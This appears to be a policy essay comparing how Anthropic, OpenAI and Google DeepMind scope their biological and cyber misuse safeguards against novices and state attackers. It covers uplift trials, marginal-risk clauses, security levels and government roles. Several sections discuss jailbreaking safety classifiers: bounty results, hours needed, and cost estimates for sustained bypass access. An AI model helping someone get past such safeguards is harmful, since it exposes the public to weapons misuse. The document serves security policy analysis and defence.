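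OpenAI also lists developments that might change its view of the attacker, including "increasingly hostile interstate dynamics". This suggests that state programmes were not its main concern in 2025, though it does not exclude them.

### Which assumption fails first against a more skilled attacker

Google's public reasoning is much shorter. According to The Decoder, the concern was that Deep Think could significantly aid low-resourced actors. Google's framework at the time described this help as uplift in dual-use scientific protocols, but did not estimate how many answers an attacker would need or for how long.

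| | Attacker | Help the company assumes the attacker needs | First assumption to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Person with a basic technical background | Dozens of answers over weeks or months | The attacker needs sustained help |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | Novices and experts working with known threats | Persistent use over weeks or months | Users cannot build dangerous help out of harmless answers |
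| Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Low-resourced actor | Significant help with protocols, for an unspecified time | Help that is significant for a beginner is also significant for the attacker |

Anthropic's argument is the most exposed to an attacker who knows more biology, because everything after the first step depends on the need for sustained help. An attacker who doesn't need that help doesn't need a universal jailbreak, so the scarcity of such jailbreaks protects much less. The classifiers would still be an obstacle, but this is one of the two areas where Anthropic admits lower protection. An attacker who knew no more biology but was better at breaking safeguards would still need sustained help. The weak point would then be Anthropic's belief that outsiders would soon find and report any jailbreak the attacker had found in secret.

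The early part of OpenAI's argument holds up better, since OpenAI names experts and blocks dangerous answers whoever asks for them. The argument fails at the evidence about harmless-looking questions. The assumption about weeks or months of use would also weaken, as would OpenAI's monitoring, because investigators have much less to notice when someone asks ten questions instead of several hundred.

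Google's wording still fits a skilled attacker as long as they have little money. How much the model helps that attacker would need new testing, because a trained microbiologist gains less than a beginner from a protocol they already partly know, but more from an answer to a problem a beginner would never reach.

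## Testing the reason that excluded attackers gain little from the model

If a developer excludes capable attackers because they would gain little from its model, researchers can in principle test that claim experimentally. Anthropic gave this reason in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose standard for protecting model weights excludes state programmes that single out the company. It wrote that further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm".

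The words "should confirm" make this a prediction. The closest later test in the policy is the follow-up assessment, in which Anthropic checks that a model under ASL-3 is still well short of the next threshold. For weapons, that threshold was CBRN-4, which concerns raising junior biologists to the level of a world-class state programme. A model could fall well short of that and still make an existing state team faster or more likely to succeed, so passing the assessment would not confirm the claim in the exclusion.

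The changelog of the same version adds a point about numbers. Anthropic left out certain employees partly because the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which also supports leaving out states, since there are few of them. Together, the two passages suggest this argument:

1. The excluded attackers are already capable, so the model adds little to their chance of success.
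2. There are few of them, while an unguarded model could help a very large number of novices.
3. An attack by one of them would do about as much harm as an attack by a novice.
4. Most of the added harm therefore comes from novices, and safeguards should aim at them.

Anthropic never states the third step, but the conclusion needs it.

### A worked example

The number of successful attacks a model adds is the number of actors, times the share who try, times the rise in their chance of success. All figures in this table are invented.

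| | Actors | Share who try | Success without the model | Success with the model | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| State programmes, smaller gain | 10 | 10% | 20% | 25% | 0.05 |
| State programmes, larger gain | 10 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.10 |

In this example, a hundred novices each gain 0.09 percentage points in their chance of success, or nine points combined. The one state programme would have to gain nine points to match them. If the model raises its chance from 20% to 25%, novices account for nearly two thirds of the added successes and Anthropic's priority looks right. If the model raises it to 30%, the state programme adds more than all the novices combined.

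Ratios don't show this, because novices rank first by ratio in both cases. Distinguishing a five-point gain from a ten-point gain would take a far better test of expert teams than anyone is likely to run on real weapons programmes.

The comparison also depends on how many attackers try and how much damage each success does. If two state programmes tried instead of one, a gain of five percentage points each would add 0.10 successes. If a state's weapon did twice as much damage as a novice's, 0.05 state successes would do as much harm as 0.10 novice ones. But a model might also encourage more novices to try. If the share who tried rose from 1% to 2%, the novices' added successes would go from 0.09 to 0.19. A chatbot is unlikely to have the same effect on governments, which decide whether to build weapons for strategic reasons.

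Anthropic itself gives reason to doubt the assumption of equal severity. In its February 2026 risk report, it writes that the people behind novel chemical or biological weapons are likely to be more sophisticated than those behind known ones, and that the impact could be larger in scale. It also cites a US State Department report as credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist.

The best argument for the exclusion is that states have reasons not to use such weapons. A pathogen can spread back to the country that released it, which may deter a government more than a terrorist. But Anthropic counts inadvertent release among the ways a novel weapon could cause a catastrophe, so a state's weapons programme could do enormous harm even if the state never decided to attack anyone. A full estimate would need a separate figure, missing from the table, for the chance that a finished weapon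 is used or escapes.

The argument is also weaker outside weapons. The standard with the exclusion covered models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, as well as models that could help with weapons. A thief needs computing power and skilled staff to get much out of an AI-research model, and states have both. Anthropic's sentence about little added harm treats the two kinds of model alike, although in its changelog Anthropic distinguishes them and argues that the danger from automated AI research generally does not depend on theft.

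### What a laboratory trial of novices found

The argument assumes that novices gain a great deal from the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this, which the researchers describe as the largest and longest trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

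For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its known genetic sequence. Graders did not know whether a sample came from a participant with AI models or one without. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four participants with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce.

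The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group that had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

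The trial's null result is weak evidence that models do not help at all. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model multiplies a novice's success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

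Tests of written plans show larger effects. In an Anthropic trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet. The ratio, 2.53, was a little under Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8. Every plan still contained critical failures. The two trials used different participants and measures, so they do not contradict each other, but a better plan evidently does not guarantee better laboratory work.

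Low novice uplift weakens the case for leaving out states. Suppose that in the worked example a model multiplied the novices' chance of success by 1.4 instead of ten. It would add about 0.004 expected successes among novices, or about 0.016 at the top of the trial's range. A state programme whose chance of success rose by five percentage points would add several times as many. A developer who cites the trial as reassurance about novices therefore can't also assume that novices pose nearly all the danger, and needs evidence that states gain very little.

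This substitution needs care because the estimate of 1.4 is for a single task, and a weapon takes many. If a model helped that much at each of five independent steps, it would multiply the overall chance of success by nearly six and add about 0.048 successes, close to the state's 0.05. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

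### Evidence about experts and well-resourced teams

Evidence about more capable attackers is thinner. Experts need less help than novices but can make better use of it, so even the direction of the difference is hard to predict. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong, which may explain why AI systems have helped professional scientists more than they helped the trial's participants. In the trial, prior experience made no detectable difference to how much the models helped with growing cells, but this cannot settle the question because nearly all the participants were beginners.

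Benchmarks suggest that current models know things many specialists don't. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on a multiple-choice test of practical virology, on which human experts averaged 22.1%. The laboratory trial shows that a model's high score does not translate directly into success for a novice using it, but the score may be a better guide to how much the model helps a virologist who can recognise a useful answer.

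Anthropic also had biosecurity staff from Deloitte, a consultancy, spend three days testing how much Opus 4 could help with known biological weapons. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would stop "many actors" in the real world. An expert might catch those errors. The exercise had no comparison group without the model, however, so it did not measure uplift.

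In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors with novel weapons. It called this threat "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations", so the judgement was less secure than a test result would be. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, a stronger model, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. It still concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons.

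The two June judgements are compatible. Since May, the threshold has required a model to replace the scarce specialists a funded team lacks, and a model can help such a team a great deal without doing that. But the 2025 exclusion depended on the model not "meaningfully" increasing what the excluded attackers could do, which is a lower bar than replacing specialists. In June, Anthropic described the model without its safeguards, which is the version a thief would get. The 2025 reason therefore seems hard to apply to Mythos 5.

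"Well-resourced threat actors" is a broad phrase, and the reason could still hold for the strongest state programmes, which may already have everything the model offers. But Anthropic's exclusion covered any state programme that singled out the company, including those with good hackers and only modest weapons expertise. A stolen model could give such a state the knowledge its own scientists lack.

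The exclusion has also remained after the list that contained it was dropped. In the February risk report, Anthropic says its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". Taken literally, this leaves out more attackers than the 2025 policy did, because the standard then still committed the company to protecting against state programmes that used untargeted techniques. Anthropic gives no reason for the exclusion in that sentence, and after June it would need a different reason from the one it gave in 2025.

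The June statement is less damaging for the released model, because well-resourced users reach Mythos 5 through its safeguards. How much they gain depends on how well those safeguards hold against people with time and money. Evidence that an unguarded model helps such users is therefore a reason to test the safeguards against them rather than leave them out.

### Marginal risk in the three frameworks

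A developer can also argue that an attacker gains little from its model because other developers' models would help just as much. All three companies allow for this marginal-risk argument.

In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. It promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

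Version 3.4 makes this idea part of the policy's basic design. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its risk report must compare competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected the decision, state the benefits of continuing and describe what the company has done to raise the alarm. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

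OpenAI's clause is narrower. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to back that up.

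However, OpenAI also lets other developers' models influence its decisions without any of these conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without invoking the marginal risk clause, and the public might never learn that the comparison affected the decision.

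Google DeepMind sets the least demanding conditions. It weighs a rival's less protected public model when deciding on a release, and it may lower the security it recommends if its own model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. It argues that some safeguards protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

| | What allows the comparison | What the company may then do | Special conditions |
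|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk | Continue development and deployment | Published comparison with competitors; approval by the board and trust if the argument plays a major role |
| OpenAI, second version | Another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own required safeguards | No meaningful rise in overall risk, public acknowledgement, and stronger protection than the rival's |
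| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Similarly capable public models have weaker safeguards or security | Accept more remaining risk, or use a lower security level | None beyond its usual internal review |

Google's point about adoption is strongest for security. If five developers hold equally capable models and one is easy to steal from, a thief will target that one, and expensive protection at the other four achieves little. The point is weaker if the attacker prefers a particular company's model or wants the most capable one.

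### When every developer cites the others

The obvious objection is that each developer can use the others' models to excuse its own. The student in the earlier example has a 0.1% chance of making a pathogen alone and a 1% chance with a model. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models with equally poor safeguards. If one withdrew its model, the student would use another and still have a 1% chance. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, yet together the three models have raised the student's chance by 0.9 percentage points. The companies could remove most of that risk if all three improved their safeguards, but under the marginal argument none of them has a reason to start.

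The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition partly addresses this. A rival's risk is avoidable if the rival would tighten its safeguards once Anthropic did, or if regulators could require both to do so. A marginal analysis would therefore have to estimate how competitors would respond, which is harder than listing their current safeguards. The policy does not specify how Anthropic would establish that a risk was unavoidable.

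Anthropic's main reply is that acting alone can make matters worse. If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument about what a single company should do, but it doesn't address how much risk the public faces. Anthropic accepts this limit by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. The February risk report puts this into practice. For known weapons, it rates both the risk Anthropic adds and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does as very low, so Anthropic did not then need to rely on its competitors' failings.

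OpenAI's reply is that it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, a requirement it includes "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Two companies that both followed this rule could not lower their safeguards step by step in response to each other, because neither could use the other to justify dropping below the other's level. But if a third company ignored the rule, both could still drop to just above its level, so their safeguards would depend on the least careful developer whose model counted as comparable.

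Each reply also depends on knowing what competitors do. Safeguards are partly secret, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to think poorly of its rivals' protections. Public acknowledgement lets the rival and outside researchers dispute the comparison. Approval by Anthropic's board and trust brings in people who did not write the analysis, though they would probably have to rely on much the same evidence about competitors.

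None of the clauses requires the developer to say which attacker the comparison concerns, though the result depends on the attacker. For a novice, the relevant rival is whichever adequate model is easiest to jailbreak. A well-funded state can run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, remove its safeguards and have specialists correct its mistakes, so for many purposes it already has an unguarded model. It lacks whatever the newest and most capable models add. A company releasing such a model may be right that novices could do as much harm with an older rival, because they could not use the extra ability, but wrong to say the same about a state laboratory that could use it.

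## Testing the reason that stopping states is infeasible or too costly

A developer that excludes states from the attackers its safeguards target may mean that no company can stop them, or that stopping them would cost too much. The first claim depends on what engineers can build, while the second needs figures for what the protection costs and how much harm it prevents. Google relied on the cost argument when it declined to recommend stronger security against states interested in cyber-capable models. Anthropic has used both arguments and tends not to separate them.

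In the February 2026 post that introduced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that some safeguards for its most advanced models, such as high robustness against misuse by state-level actors, would "likely be difficult or impossible" for it to achieve alone. The post also described the ASL-3 Deployment Standard as primarily about threat actors "with relatively modest resources and expertise", which is clearer than the 2025 policy.

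### RAND's judgement on the highest security level

To show the scale of the challenge, Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5, the security level meant to withstand top-priority state operations, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

The word "currently" matters because RAND thought several of the SL5 measures still had to be developed, since off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. But it left out measures that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. SL5 includes keeping stored weights on a completely isolated network, formally verifying key hardware and building eight independent layers of security. The main thing missing was a way to serve customers under these conditions, and RAND recommended developing specialised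 hardware to do so.

RAND did not call SL4 impossible, though it warned that SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3. Anthropic cites SL5 as impossible, but the highest level it asks anyone to reach is roughly SL4, which it recommends to the industry for novel weapons and automated research.

In an essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), contributors to the RAND report estimate that the United States would need years to protect its AI systems from hostile states, and that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. They think companies underinvest because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised system, and because a company that spends heavily on security when its rivals do not falls behind. Both reasons concern a company's willingness to pay for SL5 rather than its ability to build it.

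Developers also appear to have plenty of feasible work left. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The companies do not publish their levels, so this was a personal estimate.

### Whether the judgement applies to misuse

RAND's judgement is about stolen weights, and its study did not cover misuse of legitimate APIs. Anthropic offered no comparable evidence about misuse, although it gave misuse by states as its example of something a company might find impossible to prevent alone.

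Misuse is easier to stop than theft, because a user has to keep sending questions to the developer's own computers, where the developer can inspect the questions, fix a jailbreak and close the account. A thief needs to succeed only once, and the developer cannot get the weights back. RAND lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, including bribing staff, and most of them would not help someone who only wants answers from a chatbot.

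In other ways, misuse is harder to stop than theft. RAND's strongest remedy for theft is isolation, but a public product has to answer strangers. A state can open many accounts, and a weapons scientist's question may look the same as a vaccine researcher's. RAND did not assume that its levels would apply even to other kinds of theft. A later RAND report defined separate levels for research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

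A company can stop states from misusing its model through ordinary accounts by not releasing the model. It can also sell only to customers it has checked. A developer that calls stopping states impossible must mean that it cannot do so while selling to the general public, which is a claim about cost. This argument does not apply to theft, because a state can steal an unreleased model.

Anthropic's emphasis on acting alone also suggests that its concern is cost rather than feasibility. A classifier blocks a question equally well whether or not a rival has one. Companies could help each other in some ways, such as by sharing information about jailbreaks and banned accounts, but a rival's behaviour mainly affects how much business a strict developer loses.

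### Anthropic's cost argument

Anthropic made its fullest cost argument in the May 2025 safeguards report for Claude Opus 4, where it considered two stricter readings of its deployment standard. One would have required it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other to have safeguards that were 100% effective against the paths it had identified. It rejected both because they would demand "extraordinarily restrictive measures" whose costs were out of proportion to their benefits and which might distract from its other work on reducing risk.

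The difficulty and cost of stopping states are a good reason not to require perfect safeguards, but a standard could demand much more than Anthropic built without demanding perfection. For example, it could require safeguards to hold for six months against ten skilled people. Anthropic did not consider any such standard or estimate what a stricter one would cost.

The information Anthropic did publish suggests that ASL-3 was affordable. In its companion report on ASL-3, Anthropic expected the classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead" and wrote that some false positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake) were inevitable. Security staff made up 5.2% of its employees, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% it had anticipated. In February 2026, it described the costs of ASL-3 as reasonable.

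The safeguards report gives one figure for how much a stronger defence inconveniences users. When Anthropic retrained its classifiers on newly found jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the false positive rate on specific datasets, such as one of graduate-level biology questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Ordinary users rarely ask such questions, so the extra false positives mostly affect biologists. Anthropic thought it could reduce them by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology.

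The compute that classifiers require has since fallen sharply. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased compute by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The new version adds about 1% and refuses 0.05%. It uses less compute because a lightweight check screens all traffic and passes only about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

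In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems that Anthropic built during development. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions about CBRN weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, last generation = 100 | Share of real queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
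|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading questions and answers together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one second | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% is relative to the first published version. The improvement over the last-generation system is much smaller, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

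An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most often. A refusal rate of 0.05% is only one query in 2,000, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the low-compute check flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. To stop specialists as well as novices, a developer would probably have to block more requests about biology with both medical and military uses. The burden on legitimate research could therefore still be a good reason for leaving states out, although computing costs no longer are.

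### What a year of access might cost an attacker

Whether safeguards can stop a well-funded attacker also depends on how much work it takes to defeat them. Of the 339 people who got past the first question in the public challenge on Anthropic's earlier classifiers, four got past all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Even people who already had the other seven answers needed at least three hours of work to get the last one.

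When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it was paying outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological weapons classifiers. It calculated that the top reward came to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours. It also wrote that it could often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days.

Suppose an attacker can buy a working bypass for $26,000 and it lasts ten days. A year of continuous access would take 36.5 bypasses and cost about $950,000. The well-resourced weapons team in Anthropic's current policy, which has "millions of dollars", could afford that. The cost is also just under the $1 million that RAND gives as the upper limit for an operation by a cybercrime syndicate.

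The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, so the estimate could be repeated with the other price. A bypass that nobody reports could also last much longer than ten days.

| Price of one bypass | Days it works | Cost of a year's access |
|---|---|---|
| $26,000 | 60 | $158,000 |
| $26,000 | 10 | $949,000 |
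| $50,000 | 10 | $1.8 million |
| $26,000 | 1 | $9.5 million |
| $50,000 | 1 | $18.3 million |

Quick repairs affect an attacker's costs far more than the size of the reward does. If Anthropic fixed every bypass within a day, a year's access would cost more than many private groups could pay, though a state could still afford it. But few attackers would need a whole year. At $26,000 for every ten days of access, a two-month project would cost about $156,000, and a specialist with a single question would need only one bypass.

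These are illustrations, and the true cost could be much higher. Somebody who sells a jailbreak to a weapons programme would want more than a bounty, because they take a legal risk that a researcher who reports one to Anthropic does not. There may not be 36 bypasses for sale in a year at any price, especially as Anthropic found that fixing one kind of jailbreak can also block quite different kinds. The calculation also leaves out the cost of replacing banned accounts.

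Rewards for jailbreaks have been rising. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an earlier programme, and *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for breaking a system the company had not yet released. This may mean that jailbreaks are getting harder to find, or only that companies are competing for the same testers. Anthropic planned to watch black markets for signs that universal jailbreaks were worth more than it paid, because people might then stop reporting them.

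A state could also do the work itself. At 50 hours each, 36.5 bypasses would take 1,825 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. But the 50-hour average counts only the four people who succeeded, and an employer would have to pay those who failed too. Participants in the challenge could check their answers with an automatic grader, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. A novice would have no such feedback, but a weapons programme could have its own scientists judge the answers.

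### Test results from 2026

The challenge tested old classifiers, and the newer ones did better. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, in about 198,000 attempts. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. In the last-generation system, they had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, including four that got it to answer every question.

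If bounty hunters cannot find a universal jailbreak, an attacker cannot buy one from them for $26,000, so the estimate of $950,000 may be far too low for the new system. However, the evidence is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. If the final system had been no better than the last generation, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%, assuming the attempts were independent.

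The test was also small compared with what a state could do. One full-time employee works roughly 1,800 hours a year, so ten people could put in as many hours as the whole test in little more than four weeks. RAND describes a standard state operation as 100 people working for a year, about a hundred times the effort of the test.

The most relevant evidence about skilled attackers is in a footnote in the same paper, about the two-stage system that immediately preceded the final one. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on that system without finding a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all the questions. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. A state could hire such experts and build such tools, as Anthropic has since done for its own testing.

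These are Anthropic's tests of its own product. Cunningham and colleagues thank British and American government testers for attacking various versions but do not report those testers' results separately.

### What imperfect safeguards still achieve

An attacker who can afford a bypass may still have better uses for the money. A state could spend $950,000 on several scientists instead of on a bypass that could stop working when Anthropic updates a classifier. Paying for bypasses also makes sense only if the newest model is much better than the free ones that a state can already run.

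Jailbreaks also tend to make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions and found that its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. They found the gap between the attacks concerning because it suggests that attackers could develop jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic also searches past traffic for jailbreaks, so the risk of exposure may deter a state more than expense does. A criminal whose account is banned can open another, but a government that denies having a weapons programme risks revealing it through its questions. This protection depends on the developer recognising who is behind the account.

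Vetted access weakens the argument that stricter safeguards would burden legitimate users too much. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain classifier blocks after checking their legitimacy, basic security and record of following its rules, and it continues to monitor them. If biologists can get exemptions, Anthropic can block more for everybody else with less harm to research. Some harm would remain, because Anthropic offers exemptions only to organisations it already has a relationship with, which could leave out small laboratories and independent scientists. There is also still a risk that attackers could gain exemptions through front companies.

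A developer can limit a release instead of relying on classifiers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, and Anthropic has announced an extension of the project to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Limiting access this way keeps out a state that opens ordinary accounts, but not one that gains access through an approved organisation.

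Delaying a release altogether keeps out every outside user, and Anthropic showed with its pause in November that a company can do this alone. The company loses revenue, and legitimate users lose the model's benefits. A delay achieves less if a rival offers a comparable model, because a state may use that one instead. If no comparable model exists, even a delay of a few months gives the developer time to test its safeguards for longer than the 1,736 hours that Cunningham and colleagues reported.

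## Testing the reason that state threats are the government's job

None of the three frameworks justifies excluding states by arguing that stopping them is the government's job. That argument appears in blog posts, policy papers and commentary, but developers only imply it, so a reader has to piece it together before testing it.

Anthropic comes closest to saying that state threats are the government's job. In a February 2026 post, it called robustness against misuse by states too hard for one company and added that it had hoped to "coordinate with governments worldwide" on such safeguards. Anthropic was describing shared work and didn't claim that the duty belongs to governments. But the effect on its policy was similar, because these safeguards became recommendations to the industry.

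OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that private firms have "an important responsibility to help" with cyber threats. It suggests that government take the lead in setting up a hub where AI companies and cloud providers share information about attacks as they happen. "Help" implies that somebody else is in charge, but OpenAI never specifies where its own duty to stop a state user ends.

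Independent writers are blunter, though they mostly discuss theft. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that AI companies cannot secure their unreleased models alone. In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that laboratories can barely keep out amateur hackers, let alone China's Ministry of State Security. *The weapons of mass destruction AI* (2026), which is closer to the topic of misuse, argues that developers lack the classified intelligence to understand state and non-state threats. All three argue that companies need help, which is a weaker claim than that they have no duty.

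The full argument would run like this:

1. Governments have tools against other states that companies lack, namely intelligence services, deterrence, sanctions and treaties.
2. Companies have neither the information to recognise state attackers nor the authority to act against them.
3. The duty to stop an attacker belongs to whoever has the means.
4. Stopping states is therefore the government's job, and a developer may treat them as out of scope.

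### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The first premise is true, but the argument also depends on governments using those tools against states that misuse AI models. So far, governments have mostly tested models and hardened the systems that hackers attack.

In May 2026 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often give it models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards themselves by attacking them, including those on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

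Government testers are probably the best available stand-in for a state attacker, so this work is useful. But an evaluation measures what a model can do or how its safeguards fail, and does not identify who is using the model six months later. Participation is also voluntary, and Tom's Hardware notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), went further on hacking. It instructs agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according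 to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order also directs agencies to strengthen federal systems and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs. This is the best evidence for the first premise, because a repaired system resists a state's hackers whichever model they use. Other parts of the order do less about states. The only section on people who attack with AI, "Protection Against Criminal Actors", directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions, which pose little threat to an intelligence officer who stays in his own country. The order sets up no exchange of intelligence about suspected state users. Its tests cover only cyber abilities, so they don't address a foreign laboratory asking a model about pathogens.

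The administration may be doing more in private. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had settled the voluntary testing framework. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had not published it. Secret measures could well stop some attackers, but they cannot support a developer's public decision to leave states out, because outsiders cannot check that the government is covering state threats.

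On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its central sentence, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of the four commitments distinguishes a state from any other attacker. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Trump described the approach as self-policing.

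The accord is therefore in tension with the argument's conclusion. A defender could reply that the two are compatible, since companies can build safe products while governments deal with hostile states. That division would be sensible, but the accord covers only the companies' part.

There is even less on treaties. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to talks on AI, with a channel for incidents. Such a channel lets the two governments talk after something has gone wrong, but it does not commit either of them to keep its own weapons scientists or hackers off the other's models. More may follow from the federal "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would put the report in early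 February 2027.

### What companies know and can do

The second premise is partly right. An intelligence agency may know that a research institute is a front for a weapons programme, and a developer probably does not. In its paper, OpenAI asks governments for faster information about attackers' methods, infrastructure and ways of evading safeguards, which suggests that it lacks some of this information.

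But only the developer can see what the institute asks its model. OpenAI says it compares possible misuse with "trusted intelligence sources" to find threat actors and hijacked accounts, so it already does part of the work of recognising them. It also says that no single laboratory will have the full picture. The developer and the government each hold information the other needs, which supports a duty on both to share it.

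Authority divides in a similar way. A company cannot impose sanctions or arrest anyone, but it can refuse a question or close an account without such powers, and nobody else is in a position to do either while the misuse is happening. Even if the third premise is correct, then, it makes governments responsible for deterring a foreign government but leaves companies responsible for blocking that government's accounts.

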